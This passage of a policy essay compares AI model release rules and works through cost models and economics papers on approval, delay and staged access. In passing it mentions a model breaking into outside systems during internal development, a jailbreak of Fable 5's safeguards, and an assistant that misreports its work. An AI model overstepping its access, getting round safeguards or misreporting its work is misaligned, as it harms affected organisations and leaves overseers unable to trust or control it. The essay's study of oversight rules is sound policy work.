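One conclusion is that rules should cover internal use. Lehane wants the law to require developers to monitor for models that overstep their limits, and to notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would also apply before release. Monitoring would add to developers' computing needs, since OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the amount it monitors. Rules on internal use would also be harder to enforce than rules on public launches,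 because few outsiders know when a company starts a risky experiment.

A rule that required permission for every internal test could delay the tests that reveal dangers. OpenAI tried to avoid such a delay in August by moving its safety work to the new secure systems first. Requirements for isolation, monitoring and incident reports would address what went wrong in July more directly, and officials would not have to approve each experiment. The slow response in September suggests that outside auditors would have to check that staff follow the requirements.

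Critics of delay instead conclude that if a rule holds back releases but not internal use, companies keep working with models that the public cannot use or examine. A fixed delay keeps the gap constant in days, but the gap in ability grows if progress speeds up. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best model can complete doubles every four months. With a 60-day delay, the company's model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the public's. If the doubling time falls to two months, the ratio rises to two.

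Faster progress is plausible because developers already use their models to build new ones. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, so a model waiting for approval can help build its successor. The gap between internal and public models also matters for safety, because independent researchers cannot look for faults in a model they cannot use, and lawmakers may be debating abilities that are already out of date.

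The July attack supports internal rules because it shows that a release rule leaves out a real danger. It is weaker evidence against release delays, since it does not show that a short one does much harm. A delay widens the gap between a developer's models and those outsiders can use by more if it is longer or if the developer keeps training in the meantime. OpenAI limited the gap in August by slowing both its training and its launch, while Anthropic gave outside defenders access to Mythos Preview during the wait.

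Some campaigners want to stop all development, which would deal with both the internal danger and the gap. In early December the group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all work on frontier models, and its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A pause would also stop safeguard work like OpenAI's before the release of Astra, unless the rule exempted safety research. That exemption would be hard to define, because OpenAI made Astra safer partly by training it further.

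## The rules compared on the same set of releases

A drug cannot go on sale until the FDA approves it, while the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent danger. The other rules fall between these two or combine parts of both, and their names don't reliably indicate how they work. The table compares the rules on coverage, decision-maker, trigger, length, default and appeal.

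| Case | Covers | Who decides | What stops a release | How long | If nobody decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval since 1962 | Every new drug | FDA | Lack of approval | Until approved; target of six or ten months | Drug stays off the market | Federal courts |
| China's registration | Public services that could sway opinion | CAC | Lack of a completed filing | No deadline | Service waits | Not set out in the rules |
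| June 2026 order | Models above a secret hacking threshold | Developer | Nothing; access is voluntary | Up to 30 days | Developer may release | None under the order |
| American AI Security Act | New and substantially changed foundation models | NSA | Its recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30, plus time for fixes | Developer may release | No fast route |
| Hassabis's standards body, final stage | Frontier models from any country | Industry-funded body | A failed test | Until the model passes | Not specified | Not specified |
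| Coordinated pausing | A failed model and similar ones | Developers or a shared auditor | A failed danger test | Until the model meets a safety threshold | Pause continues | Not worked out |
| Ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Two named models | Commerce Department | A reported jailbreak | No limit; 18 days for Fable 5 | Ban continues | No obvious route |
| GPT-5.6 preview | One model family | White House, by request | Officials' view of its ability | No limit; 13 days | Preview continues | None, as officially nobody had decided anything |
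| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Model stays on sale | Hearing, then a court after the final order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Large developers' models | Federal judge | Imminent risk on the same scale, from fewer causes | As the judge orders | Model stays on sale | Higher courts |
| Companies' own holds | The company's models | The company | Its own tests and policy | As long as it likes | Company's choice | None |

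How long a rule can hold back a model depends little on how many models it covers. China's registration covers more than a thousand services and the ban in June covered two models, but neither had a deadline, and both kept products off the market until officials were satisfied. The American AI Security Act would cover every major release, but a slow reviewer could not delay one beyond day 60. A legislator can therefore choose the deadline and the default separately from the coverage.

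Appeals are the weakest part of almost every design. Only Anthropic's draft has a judge review a hold before it takes effect, and only the drug law and the two bills on targeted holds provide a clear way to go to court. Coverage under most of the rules depends on something other than danger, such as computing power or influence on public opinion. The US House text of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the rules to dangerous models below it.

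Competitors could not safely coordinate a pause under current antitrust law. An amendment filed in the U.S. House by Representative Latta of Ohio would exempt companies that coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI to reduce security risks, if they first made a written submission. That would make a joint pause easier to defend in court, but the companies would still have to agree on a time limit and a way to challenge the decision.

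### Release-days against missed dangers

A rule causes two kinds of loss in a year, the cost of delay and the harm from dangerous models that get through:

*Loss* = *c* × *D* + *M* × *n*

Here *c* is the cost of one release-day, *D* the number of release-days lost, *M* the harm from one missed danger and *n* the expected number of missed dangers. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

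Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year and one of them is dangerous. Holding a model delays its release by an extra 60 days, and if the model is dangerous, the developer makes it safe in that time. Universal review adds 30 days to every release, catches the dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly holds 10% of the safe ones. Targeted holds add no delay to releases that aren't held, catch the dangerous model 50% of the time and wrongly hold 5% of the safe ones.

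| | Universal review | Targeted holds |
|---|---|---|
| Days added to every release | 20 × 30 = 600 | 0 |
| Dangerous model held | 0.8 × 60 = 48 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
| Safe models held | 19 × 0.10 × 60 = 114 | 19 × 0.05 × 60 = 57 |
| **Release-days lost** | **762** | **87** |
| **Dangers missed** | **0.2** | **0.5** |

Universal review loses 675 more release-days and prevents 0.3 more missed dangers a year, so it is worthwhile only if one missed danger does more harm than losing 675 ÷ 0.3 = 2,250 release-days. If a release-day is worth $10 million, that harm must exceed $22.5 billion.

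Compared with no rule, targeted holds add 87 release-days of delay and prevent half a missed danger, so they are worthwhile if a missed danger does more harm than 174 release-days of delay, or $1.74 billion. On these assumptions, no rule is best when the harm is below $1.74 billion, targeted holds are best from there to $22.5 billion, and universal review is best above that. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both allow a hold at a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, which is close to the lower figure and less than a twentieth of the higher one.

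The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Days lost, universal | Days lost, targeted | Universal review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 762 | 87 | $22.5 billion |
| One release in 200 is dangerous, instead of one in 20 | 724 | 63 | $220 billion |
| Review overlaps with the developer's tests and adds 5 days | 262 | 87 | $5.8 billion |
| Targeted holds catch 70% of dangers | 762 | 99 | $66 billion |
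| Half the reviews take a second month, and models must wait | 1,062 | 87 | $32.5 billion |
| Review covers only the five most capable models, including the dangerous one | 222 | 87 | $4.5 billion |

If dangerous models are ten times rarer, the break-even point rises almost tenfold, because the review delays just as many safe models but finds a tenth as many dangerous ones. At 20 releases a year, reviewers would expect to see one dangerous model a decade.

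The overlap between the review and the developer's own testing matters almost as much. Supporters and critics of a 30-day review can agree on every other number and still disagree about the rule because one side assumes the 30 days run alongside testing and the other assumes they come afterwards. When overlap means the review delays the release by only 5 days, it is justified even if the catastrophe it might prevent is fairly modest.

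Better evidence for targeted holds has the opposite effect. If compulsory outside tests raised the catch rate of targeted holds from 50% to 70% without delaying releases, universal review would be worth its cost only above $66 billion. This gives even legislators who do not want compulsory approval a reason to make tests compulsory.

When reviews are slow, universal review can cause more delay than targeted holds and also catch the dangerous model less often. Suppose officials finish only half the reviews by day 30, and the law then allows the remaining models to be released. Every model still waits 30 days, for a total delay of 681 release-days over the year, but reviewers catch the dangerous model only 40% of the time. Targeted holds catch it more often, with a total delay of 87 release-days. If the law instead makes models wait until their reviews are finished, universal review keeps its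 safety benefit, but the total delay rises to 1,062 release-days.

Reviewing only the most capable releases costs the least, but its value depends heavily on the threshold that selects them. If the threshold misses the dangerous model one time in four, the break-even point rises from $4.5 billion to about $12.5 billion.

### A wait without a review

Some proposals would delay every model for a fixed time without requiring anyone to examine it. In the same example, a 30-day wait on top of targeted holds adds 600 release-days of delay. The wait catches no more dangerous models, so it can only help by reducing the harm from the 0.5 that the holds miss. At the first break-even figure, that harm is equivalent to 0.5 × 2,250 = 1,125 release-days a year. The wait therefore has to avert 600 ÷ 1,125, or about 53%, of that harm to justify the added delay. If it replaced the targeted holds, it would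 have to avert about 73% of the harm from every dangerous model.

That is a lot to expect from a 30-day wait. After 45 days of Mythos Preview's limited release, open-source maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The share of harm averted could be higher, since defenders may fix the worst flaws first. But for a wait that averted 14% of the harm to be worthwhile, a missed danger would have to cost more than about $86 billion. A wait would do even less against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because nobody can protect a whole population in a month.

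### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The number of releases is one of the more reliable inputs because it follows from how often the leading developers launch, though it could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40. The June order and the American AI Security Act both use a 30-day review.

The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, 18 for the return of Fable 5 and 63 for a safer version of Mythos Preview, so a 60-day hold is at the long end. If every hold lasted 18 days, the break-even point would fall only from 2,250 release-days to 2,075, because most of the delay from universal review comes from the wait that applies to every model.

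The evidence conflicts on whether the June order's 30 days would overlap with developers' existing release schedules. David Sacks thought they need not delay a launch, but the law firm Skadden's note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the government's access. The restrictions reported in the August framework also suggest that some of the time would be extra.

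The value of a release-day is mostly a guess. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a value of $10 million assumes that it loses a little under a fifth of its sales when it goes without its newest model. But some of those sales go to competitors, which is no loss to society, while customers may lose benefits worth far more than they pay. The break-even point in dollars is proportional to the value of a release-day, ranging from $2.25 billion at $1 million to $112.5 billion at $50 million.

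Nobody has measured the catch rates, the rate of false holds or the share of dangerous models. Drug regulators have decades of evidence from withdrawals and trials, and economists still dispute the results. For frontier models there are only a few anecdotes. Fable 5 looks like a false hold if Anthropic's tests were right, and Britain's AISI found a fault in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own tests did not show. The case for universal review depends entirely on a guess that the two catch rates differ by 30 percentage points.

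The harm from a missed danger is the least certain number, and its average depends on rare extremes. Suppose 99 of every 100 dangerous models do $1 billion of damage each and the other does $5 trillion. The average is then about $51 billion, more than twice the break-even point. Someone who thinks such a disaster is possible can reasonably favour universal review and still agree that most missed dangers would be modest, whereas someone who thinks it impossible will find the same rule far too expensive.

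The FRONTIER Act's assessors would face the same missing inputs when they weighed a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk.

### When to approve, withdraw or rely on liability

The formula treats a missed danger as a fixed loss, but a developer can sometimes withdraw a faulty model before it does much harm, and the threat of paying damages may stop the developer from launching one. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyses how approval, withdrawal and liability work together.

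In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests before launch, and each result raises or lowers the estimated chance that the product is good. Information keeps arriving after launch, possibly at a different speed. The best policy has three cut-offs. The firm should abandon the product if the chance falls below the lowest, launch when it reaches the highest, and withdraw the product if the chance later falls below the middle one. A planner might, for instance, set the cut-offs at 20%, 40% and 90%.

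A firm left alone would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns money even if the product is bad. If the firm captured the full social benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one would solve the problem without an approval requirement. But most firms capture only part of the benefit, and full liability then leads them to abandon good products too early, launch too late and withdraw too soon.

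The best mix therefore depends on how much benefit goes to people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, regulators should apply the ideal cut-offs for launch and withdrawal and use liability to discourage firms from persisting with doubtful products. If it is large, regulators should drop liability and set both cut-offs below the ideal, because otherwise too few firms would pay for the tests. Henry and colleagues call this lenient approval, but they mean lenient compared with the standard a planner would choose if it ran the tests itself, so their result does not show that any existing standard is too strict.

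They argue that real regulation roughly follows this pattern. Ordinary products face liability and little review, drugs go through long trials but rarely face liability, and aircraft fall in between. A drug takes 12 years on average to get from laboratory tests to approval, while the Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification. An official audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Past leniency by regulators is weak evidence that leniency was right.

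Frontier models are probably among the products whose benefits spread widely, since a researcher who cures a disease with a model's help pays only for a subscription. The theory therefore supports releasing them on a fairly modest standard of proof and monitoring them closely afterwards. This approach suits hosted models best, especially when their faults appear gradually, as with an assistant that sometimes misreports its work.

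It fits catastrophes much less well. Henry and colleagues assume in their main model that bad news arrives gradually and that a withdrawal ends the harm. They note that if harm comes as a single event, the damage is done by the time the news arrives, and liability no longer gives the firm a reason to withdraw, so a regulator would have to order the withdrawal. A developer also cannot withdraw open weights, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before launching these models.

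Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. They considered a related case, in which information appears only after a company has acted and undoing the action is costly. Developers would value such a promise, given that Fable 5 lost its market three days after a launch that officials had not objected to. The promise would be hard to defend when the concern is a model's hacking ability, because a new jailbreak can change the evidence overnight.

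### Slow adoption when harm is irreversible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the strongest economic argument for waiting. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become.

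In the version they use for their numerical example, an industry should switch only when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1) × *Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the industry's current gain from using the new technology, with output *Q*ₙ, instead of the old one, with output *Q*ₒ. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped, which is the product of the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous (*μ*), the rate at which a disaster would appear (*λ*), the chance that the industry cannot go back (*η*) and the total value it would then lose. Damage is *δ* times the new technology's output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates under the old and new technologies.

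As years pass without a disaster, *μ*, the estimated chance of one, falls and more industries should switch. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance at 20% and assumed that a disaster, if one was coming, would take 20 years on average to appear. They also assumed that half the industries could not switch back and that damage ranged from one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. By their formula, the least risky industry would start after about nine years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one. The riskiest industry would wait much longer with the faster technology than with the slower one, because the potential damage also grows faster.

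The 20% figure is a rough estimate. The paper doubled the median answer of about 10% from a survey of AI experts on existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. It also says its conclusions depend on the model and should be interpreted with caution.

The theory gives less support to a 30-day waiting period than it seems to. In its example, the estimated chance of disaster falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year, so thirty days would lower it from 20% to 19.93%, which would hardly change anyone's decision. The theory supports keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses for years, and a month is useful only if someone spends it learning much faster than they would by just waiting.

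Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox", which is closer to staged access than to a uniform wait. Industries with low potential damage can use the technology freely, and the others must wait until it has proved relatively safe. They show that a well-chosen sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone, because firms ignore part of the harm they cause and adopt too early. OpenAI did something similar when it sold GPT-6 Astra for general work but withheld its strongest hacking abilities from most customers.

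Two features of their model limit its use for release rules. It assumes a single planner controls adoption everywhere, so no foreign developer can publish an equivalent four months later. They also concede that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse directly.

### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the conclusions depend heavily on it. In his alternative, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

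His model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability *μ*, a larger harm *d*. If use is reversible, a planner who releases everything in the first period learns whether the harm is real and can stop before the second. Writing *δ* for the weight on the second period, the expected value of releasing is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

This is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs it gives imply a plus. Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 10 and *δ* is 0.9. Without learning, release would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 10%. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 17%. At 15%, the first period loses 0.5 on average, but the second is worth 0.77 because the planner continues only if the technology proved safe.

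The conclusion changes when use is irreversible. Full release in the same example is then best only below about 5.5%, because the planner cannot reverse use if harm comes to light. Between the extremes, partial release is best. At 8%, the planner should open the technology to about 65% of its possible use in the first period. Even at 11%, where a planner who could learn nothing would refuse release, releasing at about 44% is worthwhile because of what the planner learns. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm instead, this reason for early release disappears, and irreversibility favours delay.

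Gans considers laboratory learning more reliable when a product behaves the same in use as in tests, as with medicines and building materials, and less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to it. By that standard, laboratory tests are suitable for finding out whether a model can break into a simulated network, but it is easier to discover how criminals will get round its safeguards once the model is in use. Amazon reported its method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards two days after the public launch.

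Gans considers lost jobs, misinformation and weak cybersecurity, harms he describes as not unprecedented. His planner can accept a bad first period because the loss is limited. Learning by use is a poor strategy against a harm that could kill thousands of people the first time it appears, because the first evidence of the harm would be the disaster itself. Gans also finds that if harm is reversible and discovered through use, investing in limiting damage makes learning from early release less valuable, because there is less harm left to avoid.

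His partial releases resemble the staged access that Anthropic gave to Mythos Preview, from which the company learned a great deal about the model before the public could use it. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the whole model on the first day. A developer that plans to publish weights could still stage access by first hosting the model for a few weeks, while it can still switch the model off.
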